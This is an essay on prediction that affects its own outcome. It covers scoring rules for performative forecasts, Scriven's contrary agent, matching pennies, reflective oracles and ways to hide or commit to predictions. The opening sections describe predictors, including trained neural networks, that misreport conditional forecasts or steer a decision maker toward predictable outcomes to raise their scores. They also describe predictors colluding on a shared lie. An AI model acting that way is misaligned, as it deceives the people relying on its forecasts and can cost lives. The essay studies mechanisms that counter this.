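*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients with a predicted risk of death above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast can match these patients' actual risk, because any forecast up to 70% leaves it at 90% and any higher forecast lowers it to 20%. If the model is repeatedly retrained, its forecast swings back and forth across the threshold. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, with an expected quadratic score of −0.13, while any higher forecast scores below −0.41. A patient given the 70% forecast gets no extra care and probably dies.

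The hospital can avoid this problem by asking for two forecasts, the risk with extra care and the risk without it. Both can be true whatever the predictor announces, as long as the announcement affects the patient only through the hospital's decision. Boeken and colleagues fix their Covid-19 forecast the same way, because "many cases without social distancing, few with it" stays true whichever policy follows.

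But the hospital sees only what happens under the option it chooses, so it can score only the forecast for that option. If the predictor honestly reports 90% without extra care and 20% with it, the hospital gives the care, and the expected score is −0.16. If the predictor reports 90% and 95%, extra care looks useless, the hospital withholds it, and the expected score rises to −0.09. The 90% forecast is true, and the false 95% forecast is never tested because the hospital withheld the care. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that with one predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the decision maker gets her preferred option.

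Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and reward each with its own score minus the average score of the others. For each option, the hospital uses the most favourable forecast from any predictor, then picks the option that looks best. A predictor no longer gains by steering the hospital towards a more predictable patient, because doing so raises every predictor's score equally and the subtraction cancels the increase.

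Suppose two predictors both tell the lie about extra care. The hospital withholds the care, and each predictor gets zero. If one instead reports the true 20%, the hospital gives the care. The honest predictor's quadratic score then averages −0.16 and the liar's −0.7225, so after subtraction the honest one gains 0.5625 and the liar loses as much. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no predictor can do better by changing its own report, the decision maker takes the option she would prefer if she knew the truth, and all forecasts for that option are honest. Among rules that treat predictors, options and outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition can achieve that result.

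Hudson also tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained to maximise their own score, accounting for their influence on the decision maker, became very accurate about the actions she chose. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and her results stopped improving. With joint scoring, her results and the accuracy across all actions both kept rising. Joint scoring also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it.

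The theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. In the experiments, the method also worked when the predictors disagreed slightly, but real forecasters may disagree much more. The options must also be described in enough detail. Hudson's example is a diner who asks how much she would enjoy each restaurant without saying what she would order. A predictor can then persuade her to order a cheap dish by forecasting that she won't enjoy the meal. Joint scoring also doesn't penalize predictors who all tell the same lie, because they score zero, just as they would if they were all honest. They could therefore lie together if they had some other reason to and could trust each other to keep to the same lie.

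Conditional forecasts also cover only what will happen if the walker goes left, not whether she will. Competition between predictors can still help with that second question. Suppose two predictors each announce a probability to the suggestible walker, she reacts to the average, and each receives its own score minus the other's. One announces the true 50% and the other announces 100%. She hears an average of 75% and turns left 72.5% of the time. The penalty for error is about 0.051 for the first predictor and 0.076 for the second, while the penalty for unpredictability is the same for both and cancels. The second predictor therefore loses by 0.025, and with this walker any other departure from 50% also loses to a rival who announces 50%.

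Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for prediction markets, where no subtraction is needed if every trader is small. A trader who can barely move the market's forecast has little to gain from influencing the outcome, so the market's forecast is close to a fixed point.

### Paying only for the error

Boeken and colleagues suggest two remedies that need only one predictor. In the first, the decision maker rewards the predictor based on how well things turn out for her, plus a bonus for accuracy that is too small to affect which option it recommends. If each surviving patient is worth one point, extra care is worth 0.8 points on average and ordinary care 0.1, so a bonus of less than 0.7 points can't make misleading the hospital worthwhile. Hudson's objection to rewards of this kind is that people often can't write down how much they value every possible outcome.

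The second remedy is to remove the penalty for unpredictability from the score. If a predictor announces p on n similar occasions, and the agent does the act on a share s of them, it pays

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

On average this equals the squared error alone. A predictor that tells the suggestible walker "100%" would receive an average penalty of 0.0025 per forecast, and one that tells her "50%" would receive none, so the honest forecast now scores better. The formula requires at least two similar occasions, so it can't be used for a choice that someone makes only once. It also gives every fixed point the same score, so the predictor has no incentive to steer people from one to another, but no reason to choose the best one either.

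*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) leaves that choice to a separate program, which picks among several fixed points using explicit criteria that people can audit. When there is no fixed point, the program can pick the forecast closest to being true. That seems reasonable for a walker at a fork, but it can be dangerous when lives depend on the forecast. In Hudson's intensive care unit, the single forecast closest to being true is again 70%, and the patient again gets no extra care.

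## The agent who does the opposite of what is predicted

Some people try to leave an honest predictor with nothing true to announce. A *contrary agent* has a policy of doing something other than what the predictor predicts. If he announces a single act, she does a different one, so no such announcement is a fixed point. She can do this as long as she hears the prediction and cares more about proving him wrong than about which act she does.

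Scriven agrees that we can correctly predict that such a person will always do the opposite of what is forecast, but points out that we learn less from this the more options she has. At a fork with two paths, an onlooker who hears the man say "left" knows that she will go right. If there are ten paths and he says "the third", the onlooker knows only that she will take one of the other nine.

### Defying words, defying predictions and acting at random

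The simplest contrary agent hears a prediction and does the opposite. Ismael's red-and-green box works the same way, and *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) describes an optical version. A program forecasts which of two light detectors will click, and a controller receives the forecast during the same run and adjusts the phase of the light so that the other detector clicks.

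Someone may instead want to defy what the predictor really believes, whatever he says. Suppose the man at the fork says "left" while privately predicting that the walker will go right. If she defies his words, she goes right, as he expected. If she guesses his real prediction and wants to prove it wrong, she goes left, which makes his announcement true and his private prediction false. Scriven calls this second motive "contrapredictive" and distinguishes it from countersuggestibility, although the same person may have both.

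A contrapredictive person can react to a prediction even if she doesn't hear it. In one of Scriven's examples, a man smirks and tells a friend that he knows what the friend will decide about marrying a girl, but doesn't say what. To defy him, the friend first has to work out which decision the man expects.

If the friend can't work out what has been predicted, he can toss a coin. If he picks among n acts with equal probability, a predictor who can't foresee the result of the draw has a 1/n chance of being right. Scriven notes that dice are predictable in principle but that, on the view of quantum theory he considers best supported, a quantum device is not.

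People and animals can also vary their behaviour without a device. Neuringer and Jensen cite experiments in which rewards controlled how much behaviour varied, from rigid repetition to what looked random. *The Predictably Unpredictable Operant* describes prey animals that escape by moving erratically, and notes that they may simply run away while the predator is still distant.

An agent who only defies predictions they are shown can't deliberately falsify a sealed one, but an agent who can work out what the sealed prediction says might still do so.

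### A proof about predictions nobody announces

Scriven argues that a predictor may have no correct prediction to put in the envelope. His proof has three conditions:

1. The agent chooses rationally among n acts, where n is at least 2. She is physically able to do each of them and must do one.
2. She is contrary towards this predictor. Let vᵢ be the value to her of act i if he has predicted it, and let u be the extra value of doing an act he hasn't predicted. She is contrary if u is greater than the difference between the largest vᵢ and the smallest.
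3. She knows what information the predictor has about her, and can work out everything it implies about her choice before she has to make it.

Under the second condition, she would rather surprise the predictor with her least favourite act than do her favourite act as predicted. Suppose a guest values tea at 5, coffee at 4 and water at 1. Tea is worth 4 more to her than water, so she counts as contrary if surprising her host is worth more than 4 to her.

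This condition is stricter than necessary. Surprise only has to be worth more than the gap between her two favourite drinks. If it is worth only 2, she still has coffee when he predicts tea (4 + 2 = 6, against 5) and tea when he predicts anything else, so she defies every prediction without ever drinking water. With two acts, the two versions of the condition are equivalent.

The proof then runs as follows:

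1. Suppose the predictor's information implies that she will do a particular act, m, and that she does it.
2. She can derive the same conclusion from the same information. Since he is rational, she knows that he has predicted m.
3. Some other act now has more value to her than m, so she chooses another act.
4. She therefore doesn't do m, which contradicts step 1.

If an agent does the opposite of whatever is predicted, any prediction that the information implies about her must be false. If the information is all true, it can't imply anything false, so it implies no prediction of what she will do. According to Scriven, this holds even if the predictor knows everything about her.

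He might still guess correctly, but he would have no good reason to trust the guess. Scriven counts skills and instruments as part of the predictor's information, so a mysterious device doesn't help the man for long. Suppose it has correctly predicted the walker's last hundred turns. He now has a reason to trust its next reading. But if the walker knows about this record and can get the same reading, the record also gives her a reason to do the opposite, which makes the device fail.

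The third condition is hard to meet. Suppose the walker thinks that the man knows only about her habit of going left. She infers that he predicts "left", and turns right. But he also knows that she is contrary and that she has read his old notes about her, so he has written "right" in the envelope. His prediction is correct even though she did her best to defy him. Scriven allows for such cases, but adds that if the man keeps acting on his hidden knowledge, his successes will reveal it. A predictor with a secret source should therefore save it for an occasion when a lot is at stake.

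Scriven also thinks a contrary agent can falsify predictions about frequencies. If the predictor concludes that she will choose from the first half of the list r% of the time, she can choose from it (100 − r)% of the time. This fails when r is 50, because both figures are then 50. To defeat that prediction too, she needs a rule with a jump in it, like Bob's.

### What replicating the prediction is worth

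An agent who wants to surprise the predictor can either draw lots or replicate his prediction and avoid it. If she draws lots, he is right with probability 1/n, so she gets the value of surprise with probability 1 − 1/n. If she replicates his prediction, she gets it for certain. The gain is

u − u(1 − 1/n) = u/n.

If the agent has two possible acts, choosing at random already surprises the predictor half the time, so replicating his prediction gains her half the value of a surprise. With ten acts, choosing at random surprises him nine times out of ten, and the gain falls to a tenth.

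The formula leaves out her preferences among the acts. Suppose surprise is worth 6 to the guest above and her host predicts tea. If she picks one of the three drinks at random, she gets an average of 3.33 from the drink and 4 from the chance of surprising him, for a total of 7.33. If she works out his prediction, she chooses coffee and gets 4 + 6 = 10. Her gain is 2.67 rather than u/n = 2, because she also avoids the chance of getting water.

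All this assumes that there is a prediction to replicate. By Scriven's own proof, a predictor who knows that the agent is contrary, and has no information that the agent lacks, can't derive a prediction and has to guess. Replication therefore helps the agent mainly against a predictor who doesn't know that she is contrary. Scriven concludes that a predictor who does know can have no reliable grounds for expecting anything but a random choice.

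An agent trying to avoid being predicted can gain by finding more options. Scriven gives a Cold War example in which the Soviet Union might attack either of two American cities, and the United States puts all its antimissile missiles in one of them. The United States has a 50% chance of choosing the right city and a 75% chance of stopping the attack there, or 37.5% overall. If the Soviet Union adds three more cities as possible targets, the overall chance falls to 20% × 75% = 15%. Some of the new targets may be worth less to the attacker, but the added surprise can outweigh that.

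### Turning one's head the other way

Scriven describes an experiment on himself in which a predictor has to say whether Scriven will turn his head left or right. The predictor knows little about Scriven, so he guesses and announces his guess, and Scriven turns the other way. This is Scriven's answer to a possible objection, that an agent would have to do what was predicted if the predictor really knew everything about her.

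Each guess had an even chance of matching the one an all-knowing psychologist would have made. After ten rounds, there is only one chance in 1,024 that none of the defied guesses matched hers. Scriven concludes that he can show, to any level of significance, that he is free to defy even her.

The test doesn't need an all-knowing psychologist. The comparison with one is awkward, because she would know that Scriven was going to defy whatever she announced. Once the predictor has said both "left" and "right", and Scriven has defied both, we have seen his reaction to each possible announcement. If the predictor guesses at random, the chance that both words come up within ten rounds is about 99.8%. The test assumes that Scriven reacts the same way each time, which is plausible when he has decided to in advance. He calls such a reaction "a fairly trivial feat".

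The test is good evidence that people can defy a prediction they hear, but it doesn't show that they can work out one they haven't been told. In that case Scriven relies on his third condition, which lets the agent reproduce the prediction and announce it to herself.

Even an agent who can do the opposite of what is predicted can't defeat every predictor. Suppose a second man knows that the first has predicted "left", and so predicts that the walker will go right. If she knows about both men, she has to choose which one to prove wrong. In general, an agent with n possible acts can defeat at most n − 1 predictors who all expect different acts, because n such predictors would cover every act. But if a thousand predictors all say "left", she can defeat them all by going right.

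### Who finishes calculating first

Reversing the prediction, which people often suggest, doesn't answer the proof. Suppose the predictor's data point to "left", and he predicts "right" because he knows that the walker will do the opposite. This works if she has replicated only his first thought. But however many times he reverses his prediction, he has to settle on a final one, and if she replicates that, she defies it. Lewis and Richardson give this explanation in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. Their own objection, published in 1966, is about how much calculation each side has to do.

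The walker's escape shows that nobody could predict her only if the predictor has complete data, makes no errors, and can do enough calculation to reach his prediction. Otherwise his failure shows only that he lacked something he needed. She must meet the same conditions, or she might not work out his prediction in time. But she is trying to reproduce his calculation and he has to allow for hers, so the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. The proof works only if there is some pair of amounts that lets both finish. Lewis and Richardson call this the *Compatibility Premise*, and say that Scriven uses it without noticing.

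They illustrate it with two diagrams. The horizontal axis shows the amount of calculation available to the agent and the vertical axis the amount available to the predictor, so each point is a possible contest. In one region the predictor has enough to finish calculating against the agent he faces, and in another the agent has enough to finish against her predictor. In the first diagram the two regions overlap at the upper right, where both have a lot, and any contest there goes as Scriven says. In the second they don't overlap, so at every point at least one side runs out before finishing.

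We can use invented numbers to show how each diagram could arise. Suppose each side needs 10 units of calculation plus half of whatever the other has. If both have 20 units, both can finish, as in the first diagram. Now suppose each side needs 10 units more than the other has. If both have 20, neither can finish. No pair of amounts, however large, lets both finish, because each would have to exceed the other. We should expect this second case if each side has to run through the other's whole calculation and then do some work of its own.

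Lewis and Richardson compare the problem to an arms race, where two countries can both be satisfied only if there is some pair of armament levels at which each has enough, given what the other has.

If the regions don't overlap, the predictor is right whenever he finishes and the agent doesn't, because she can't learn his prediction in time to defy it. When he doesn't finish, he has to guess, and she avoids being predicted unless his guess happens to be right.

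Lewis and Richardson see no reason to accept the Compatibility Premise, and they think its leading to Scriven's conclusion is a good reason to reject it. There is a stronger argument for their view, though this one may seem to beg the question. Suppose the walker's choice does follow from the data and the laws of nature. A predictor who finishes a faultless calculation from them will then be right. But if the walker also finishes the calculation, she defies his prediction and he is wrong. He can't be both right and wrong, so they can't both finish. The steps of Scriven's proof are valid, but under this supposition they show that nobody can meet his third condition against an ideal predictor.

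### Every predictor has someone who escapes him

Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there is some agent who escapes him, but they say Scriven needs the claim that some agent escapes every predictor. They trace the confusion between these claims to the sentence "both can in principle do enough to finish." It may mean that the predictor could do enough against any given agent and the agent could do enough against any given predictor, which is harmless. Or it may mean that both could do enough against each other, which is the Compatibility Premise.

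A walker who comes to the same fork every day shows how the first claim can be true without the second. Each day, two predictors make sealed predictions of which way she will go. Predictor A says "left" on the first day, and after that predicts that she will do what she did the day before. Predictor B says "right" on the first day, and after that predicts that she will do the opposite of what she did the day before.

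| | Walker who alternates, starting with right | Walker who always goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | wrong every day | right every day |
| Predictor B | right every day | wrong every day |

Each predictor has a walker who always escapes him, and each walker has a predictor who always catches her.

The same holds for computer programs in general. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg considers programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit. For any such predictor, we can write a program that runs it at each step and outputs the opposite digit, so that the predictor is wrong every time. For any sequence that a program can generate, we can also write a predictor that is never wrong about it, because it runs that program to get the next digit. If a predictor answers at random, the other program can estimate the odds of each answer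 and output the less likely digit, which keeps the predictor's success rate from rising much above one half.

Legg gives the programs as much time as they need, so they are limited only by what they contain. The program that does the opposite of what a predictor forecasts contains that predictor plus a short instruction to reverse its answers. A predictor that gets this program right contains the program plus a little more code. Neither kind of program can stay ahead permanently, because a slightly longer program of the other kind can always overtake it.

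Scriven compares his result with Gödel's theorem. According to the theorem, certain kinds of mathematical system always contain some unprovable formula, however much we strengthen them, but the formula may differ from one system to the next. Scriven says that each increase in the predictor's knowledge similarly makes new predictions possible and others impossible. The comparison is fair, but it supports only the claim that for every predictor there is someone he cannot predict.

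Lewis and Richardson also consider an agent with no limit on her calculation, who puts off her choice until she has either duplicated the prediction or found out that the predictor can't finish. She would escape every predictor whose calculation is limited, even without the Compatibility Premise. Lewis and Richardson reply that if an agent can be unlimited, so can a predictor. If the two meet and one of them finishes, the other can work through the completed calculation and finish too, which would make the Compatibility Premise true. If the premise is false, neither ever finishes, so the unlimited agent would have to be capable of calculating forever. Lewis and Richardson accept that an agent's limit may be as high as we like, but not that she may have no limit.

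This seems right for a walker who has to be home by dark, and Scriven's own third condition gives her a deadline. It is less decisive against an idealised program. Such a program would eventually stop against any predictor that stops, and would run forever only against another program like itself. But a program that runs forever never chooses, so it doesn't falsify a prediction.

### Matching pennies

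Game theorists study the contest between a predictor and a contrary agent as *matching pennies*. Each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. The predictor wins if the coins match, and the agent wins if they differ.

| | Agent shows heads | Agent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor shows heads** | predictor wins | agent wins |
| **Predictor shows tails** | agent wins | predictor wins |

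In each of the four cells, the loser would have won by turning over their own coin. So if both players have to choose heads or tails, there is no *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

If the agent and the predictor may randomise, the game has exactly one equilibrium. Suppose the agent shows heads with probability q. The predictor wins with probability q if he shows heads and 1 − q if he shows tails. If q is above one half, he does best by always showing heads, but then she does best by never showing heads, which contradicts q being above one half. The same reasoning rules out q below one half, so q must be one half. The predictor must also show heads with probability one half, since otherwise she could gain by favouring the side he shows less often.

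The agent's odds stay at 50/50 even if she likes one act better. Suppose a guest values tea at 5, coffee at 4 and surprise at 2, and her host cares only about guessing correctly. In equilibrium, he guesses "tea" three quarters of the time. Tea is then worth 5 + 2 × ¼ = 5.5 to her and coffee is worth 4 + 2 × ¾ = 5.5, so she is indifferent between them. She chooses each half the time, because if she chose tea more often, he would always guess tea. Her preference for tea therefore affects only his guesses. Scriven suggests that a contrary agent's stable strategy leans slightly towards the acts she likes, by an amount that depends on the predictor's sensitivity. That can be right only if the predictor is slow to notice the lean.

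In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) imagine matching pennies played by two computer programs that each have the other's code. If each runs that code to find out the other's move, neither ever finishes. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which cup Westley has poisoned by considering what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks.

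Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the endless loop with an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*. A program can query it to find out whether the probability that some program outputs 1 is above or below a given number. If the probability is exactly that number, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, and then does the opposite of the answer. The oracle can be correct only if it gives each answer with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

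This is a consistent prediction of a contrary agent, but it describes her chances before the coin lands. Once the program has the oracle's answer, its action is determined. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that programs which use such an oracle to choose their best move always play a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies they therefore play 50/50, and the randomness comes from the oracle rather than the players.

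### Rational players who can't learn to predict each other

In ordinary matching pennies, each player can work out that the other will show heads half the time. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, change the prizes so that neither player can do this. A and B play once a day. A wants the coins to match, and B wants them to differ. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If only A shows heads, A buys B a Coke, and if only B does, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes the prizes, so each has to learn from how the other plays.

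After ten days, B has alternated perfectly between tails and heads, and tails is due next. A predicts tails and decides to show tails. But if B is also good at predicting, she foresees this and shows heads, so A's prediction is wrong. The same problem arises whenever both are sure to show a particular side and both know it, because the one who is about to lose would switch. For both to predict well, at least one must be about to randomise.

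A rational player randomises only if both sides have exactly the same expected value to her. Suppose the first ten days lead B to think that A will show heads with probability 0.127. She is willing to toss a coin only if

0.127 × (buying a cone) + 0.873 × (getting chips) = 0.127 × (getting a coke) + 0.873 × (buying a milkshake),

where each bracket stands for how much she likes or dislikes that result. There are about a million possible histories of ten days' play (4¹⁰), so given her initial beliefs, B can have arrived at only finitely many predictions. Her tastes, on the other hand, could have been any numbers within some range. The probability that they exactly satisfy one of finitely many such equations is zero. So neither player ever randomises, and every day at least one of them predicts badly.

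This version of the argument, which Foster and Young take partly from earlier work by Jordan, assumes that the players think only about today's prize. Their theorem covers players who plan ahead, who could in principle settle into an elaborate pattern that both can follow. It applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and in which both players use all their acts at least some of the time in every equilibrium. Foster and Young then add small random amounts to the prizes, drawn once and known only to the player concerned. However the players learn from each other's moves, with probability 1 at least one of them never learns to predict the other, in the sense that the average squared error of that player's forecasts does not shrink to zero.

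Foster and Young write in their published abstract that the forecast probabilities are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", so a player might still predict well on many days. Under the theorem, A could also learn to predict B, as long as B doesn't learn to predict A. Lewis and Richardson reached a similar result for a single choice, where the predictor wins if he finishes his calculation and the agent doesn't finish hers.

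The result also depends on perfect rationality. A player who always chooses the better side, even when it is better by only a billionth of a cent, will almost never choose at random. Real people with such a slight preference might choose either side. If their odds of choosing a side rise gradually as it becomes more attractive, they react more like Bob misreading his dial, and an opponent may be able to learn those odds.

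Wyeth and colleagues offer another solution, in which the players remain rational. They build on Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 proof that players learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using. It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. Wyeth and colleagues construct one with a reflective oracle, and prove that the players come close to an equilibrium when they repeatedly play a known game.

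Their result is compatible with Foster and Young's, because the prizes can no longer vary by arbitrary amounts, and the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until heads and tails have exactly equal value, so that the players can randomise rationally. A computer could approximate the oracle ever more closely, but could never calculate how close it had come. Foster and Young's result still holds for players whose only evidence is each other's past moves.

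Someone who only watches the game may find it much easier to predict than the players do. Foster and Young discuss a simple learning rule called *fictitious play*, in which each player assumes that the other will show heads as often as in the past, and chooses the best reply. In matching pennies, the long-run share of heads approaches the equilibrium share, so an observer could correctly forecast how often heads will come up. The players' forecasts also approach that share, but they are badly wrong about each day's play, because the opponent is always certain to show one particular side. An observer who knew that both players followed this rule, and how they broke ties, could calculate every move in advance, as long as the players didn't learn the results.

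## Unreadable answers, lies and silence

A predictor can still be right about a contrary agent if he keeps her from finding out his prediction until she has acted. Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* notes that a perfect predictor can exist in the same world as a box like Ismael's, which flashes whichever colour it is not predicted to flash. A contradiction arises only if the predictor predicts what the box will do, someone feeds that prediction into the box, and the box works properly. A predictor who can't break the box therefore has to keep his prediction from being fed into it.

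A predictor can keep a person from learning his prediction by writing it in a language she can't read, lying about it, or saying nothing. The ideas behind these methods are in Scriven's 1965 paper, though he doesn't list them as a predictor's options. Scriven argues that a prediction defeats itself only if a listener understands it. He also accepts that a predictor can keep his predictions secret, and warns that what someone announces is a poor guide to what he predicts.

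### Answering in a code

Suppose the man at the fork holds up a card with a circle or a triangle on it. In his code, the circle means "You will turn left" and the triangle means "You will turn right". The walker would do the opposite of any prediction she understood, but she doesn't know the code. If she would turn the same way whichever card she saw, he can make a true prediction by showing the card for that direction.

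Syrakos (2023), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, explains why this works. A person who defies a spoken prediction is reacting to its meaning. If she spoke a different language, the same sounds would not make her defy it, but a translation would.

She may still react to how the card looks. If the triangle reminds her of an arrow pointing left and the circle of a road sign on the right, she may go left when she sees the triangle and right when she sees the circle. Both cards would then be false, even though she doesn't know what they mean. So the man has to test each card on his model of her, just as he would test a sentence.

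He is much more likely to have a true card if the code has more symbols. Suppose it has ten, of which five would send her left and five right. Before he meets her, he picks at random which five mean "left". He has no true card only if those five are exactly the five that would send her right. There are 252 ways to choose five symbols from ten, so the chance of this is about 0.4%. Extra symbols help, unlike extra wordings in plain English, because she can't work out what they mean and so can't deliberately defy them all.

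The man has to fix his code in advance, as an example from Syrakos shows. Five dominoes stand in a row, and someone topples the first. Each knocks over the next, except that the last one stays up if a heavy block is in the slot just behind it. The predictor has to state what the last domino will do by placing the block. Putting it in that slot means "it will fall", and putting it further away means "it will stay up". Whichever statement the predictor makes is false. If we swap the two meanings, whichever statement the predictor makes is true, although the dominoes behave exactly as before.

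A predictor who chooses his code after the walker has acted can therefore never be wrong, because he can say the circle meant whichever way she went. To make a real prediction, he has to write the code down beforehand and leave it with someone who won't change it or show it to her. Syrakos argues that physical marks are a prediction only for a mind that connects them with what they stand for, as meteorologists do with the patterns of bits in a weather computer. Whoever keeps the code can make that connection, even if the walker can't.

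In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Askell considers the possibility that the prediction machine breaks down or prints gibberish every time researchers try to show rebellious Bob its answer. Unlike an answer in code, gibberish has no meaning to decode, so it predicts nothing. Askell thinks such mishaps wouldn't make it true that the machine can always predict Bob. Even if the two never managed to communicate, they still couldn't both succeed if they did. Answering in code wouldn't make the claim true either. The machine could be right about Bob, but only because he hadn't received a prediction that he could defy.

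The walker can defy the card again if a friend translates it for her. If the friend whispers that the circle means "left", the walker goes right. If the man had known that the friend would be there, he would have included the friend in his model and found that neither card would come true. A friend who arrives after the walker has turned can't change which way she goes.

The walker may also learn the code by herself. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an essay on how signals get their meaning, uses a model called a *sender–receiver game*. The sender sees some fact about the world and sends a signal, and the receiver has to guess the fact from the signal. If both gain when the guess is right, they gradually settle on what each signal means. A walker who passes the fork every day can learn the man's code in a similar way. If he is always right, she has gone left after every circle and right after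 every triangle, and she will soon notice. She can then defy the cards, so the more reliable he is, the sooner his code stops working. He can avoid this by drawing up a new random code for each day, again in advance, so that she can't use earlier cards to read today's.

### Lying to a contrary agent

Lying is simplest with a walker who defies whatever she hears. The man says "left" while privately predicting "right". She goes right, so his private prediction is correct even though his announcement was false.

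She knows that she is about to turn right, but she wrongly thinks that the man expected her to go left, and she walks away believing that she has proved him wrong. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* tries out a definition under which a signal is deceptive if it makes the receiver's beliefs less accurate and benefits the sender. The man's remark meets both conditions if he gains by being right about her.

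With more than two paths, he needs to know more about her. If there are ten and he says "the third", he has to know which of the other nine she will take instead.

The lie also works only as long as she doesn't realize it's a lie. The super-psychologist revealed his trick by printing in Fred Schmidlap's book that Fred would read "green" and wear pink. If he had printed only "green" and kept "pink" to himself, he would have correctly predicted Fred's socks even though the book was wrong about them.

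Now suppose the walker finds out that the man is lying, and she wants to prove his real prediction wrong. She can do this by taking the path he names, since he doesn't expect her to take it. She doesn't need to know which path he does expect, so this works with ten paths as well as with two.

But she is now doing what he tells her, so every announcement has become a fixed point. If he realises this, he can start telling the truth. He says "left", privately predicts "left", and both are correct. When she notices that he has become honest, she goes back to doing the opposite, which gives him a reason to lie again.

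| What she thinks he is doing when he says "left" | What she thinks he privately predicts | Which way she goes |
|---|---|---|
| Saying what he expects | left | right |
| Lying, because he expects her to defy his words | right | left |
| Telling the truth, because he expects her to think he is lying | left | right |
| Lying, because he expects her to see through that | right | left |

The table could go on forever. The man's private prediction is correct if he knows which row she is in, or at least whether she will take the path he names. If he underestimates her by one row, he is wrong. If neither can tell how far the other has thought ahead, they are playing matching pennies, with the man betting on whether she will do as he says. Her best strategy is to follow his words exactly half the time. Lewis and Richardson use the phrase "guess against guess" for the similar case in which the predictor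 can't finish his calculation and the agent can't copy his guess.

His words no longer give her any information by then. The sender–receiver model predicts this when the two players want opposite things. If the sender gains from the receiver's mistakes, any reliable link between his signals and the facts would help the receiver, so he has a reason to break it. Eventually the signals mean nothing, and he can't lie with them, because a lie requires a meaning that the listener already relies on.

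A lie can last longer if it is rare. A commenter on the essay imagines a population that is 49% good and 51% evil. Everyone tells the truth except for 2% of the population, all of them evil. A stranger who says he is good then has a 96% chance (49/51) of being good, up from 49% before he spoke, so the liars still benefit even though everyone knows they exist. Similarly, a predictor who is honest with most walkers may be able to keep lying to one contrary walker, provided she doesn't realise that he treats her differently.

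She can also misjudge what he expects when he is telling the truth. Scriven gives the example of a host who tells a guest, "I'm giving you a party tomorrow evening, and you won't be able to predict it." The guest reasons that the announcement would let him predict such a party, so the host can't be going to give one, and he expects no party. When the host gives one, the guest is surprised, as the host said he would be.

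The liar's private prediction counts only if he fixed it before the walker turned, for example by leaving a note with a friend. Otherwise he can say "left" and claim success whatever she does. If she goes left, he can say he was right, and if she goes right, he can say he was lying and knew she would. The friend could also learn to use the lies themselves, because with two paths, someone who always names the wrong one is as good a guide as someone who always names the right one.

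### Sealed predictions

The predictor can avoid the dishonesty by keeping his prediction from the agent until she has acted. Scriven insists that this still counts as prediction: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." Broadview Press likewise says that the psychologist could correctly work out the colour of Fred's socks, so long as he keeps it secret or doesn't let Fred read the book. Yuret's programmer can also know everything that will happen at the simulated train station, but he can't share it with a traveller who does the opposite of whatever she sees on the monitor.

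A sealed prediction always has a correct answer, because the agent will do the same thing whichever prediction is in the envelope, unless she can work out the prediction for herself. She may still react to the envelope itself. If the man at the fork waves it at her, he has to predict what she will do after seeing it, which may differ from what she would have done on an ordinary walk.

He also has to keep it closed until he can no longer make the prediction false. In a question sent to AskPhilosophers, a demon gives a man an envelope and tells him to open it after he has made his lunch. The man opens it as he is about to bite into his sandwich, and finds that the demon has predicted the sandwich correctly. If the demon predicted what the man would make, the prediction has already come true. If the demon predicted what he would eat, he can still make it false by putting the sandwich down and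 eating something else.

A seal also has to hide the prediction from anyone else who could change the outcome and might want to. At the fork, that includes a friend who would run after the walker and tell her. Scriven points out that a prediction of a comet's return might lead people to intercept and destroy the comet, although Merton chose Halley's comet as his example of something that a prediction can't affect.

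An envelope in the predictor's own pocket proves little, since he could have prepared two. A modern alternative is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the prediction. A *hash function* computes this fingerprint by turning any text into a short string that looks random. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 256 binary digits, usually written as 64 letters and numerals. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a very different one. These functions are designed so that nobody can feasibly recover an unknown text from its fingerprint or find two texts with the same fingerprint.

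The man could use one like this:

1. Before the walk, he writes down his prediction and publishes its fingerprint.
2. The walker turns left or right.
3. He publishes the text, and anyone can run it through the function and check that the fingerprints match.

He can't change his prediction afterwards, because he would need a different text with the same fingerprint. Nobody has to look after an envelope, and the date of publication proves that he made the prediction in time.

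But if the text is just "left" or "right", the walker can work out the prediction straight away. Without reversing the function, she can run both words through it and see which result matches the one he published. To prevent this, the man has to add some random text to his prediction before he takes the fingerprint, and keep it secret until she has turned. Four random digits aren't enough, because a computer can try all 20,000 combinations of a word and a number almost instantly. With 128 random binary digits, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities for each word, and a computer trying a trillion a second would need more than 10¹⁹ years to test them all.

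He still has two ways to cheat. He could publish a fingerprint of each possible answer in a different place and later reveal only the correct one. To prevent this, everyone has to agree beforehand which fingerprint counts. He could also refuse to reveal the text when his prediction turns out to be wrong, so an observer should count a refusal as a failed prediction.

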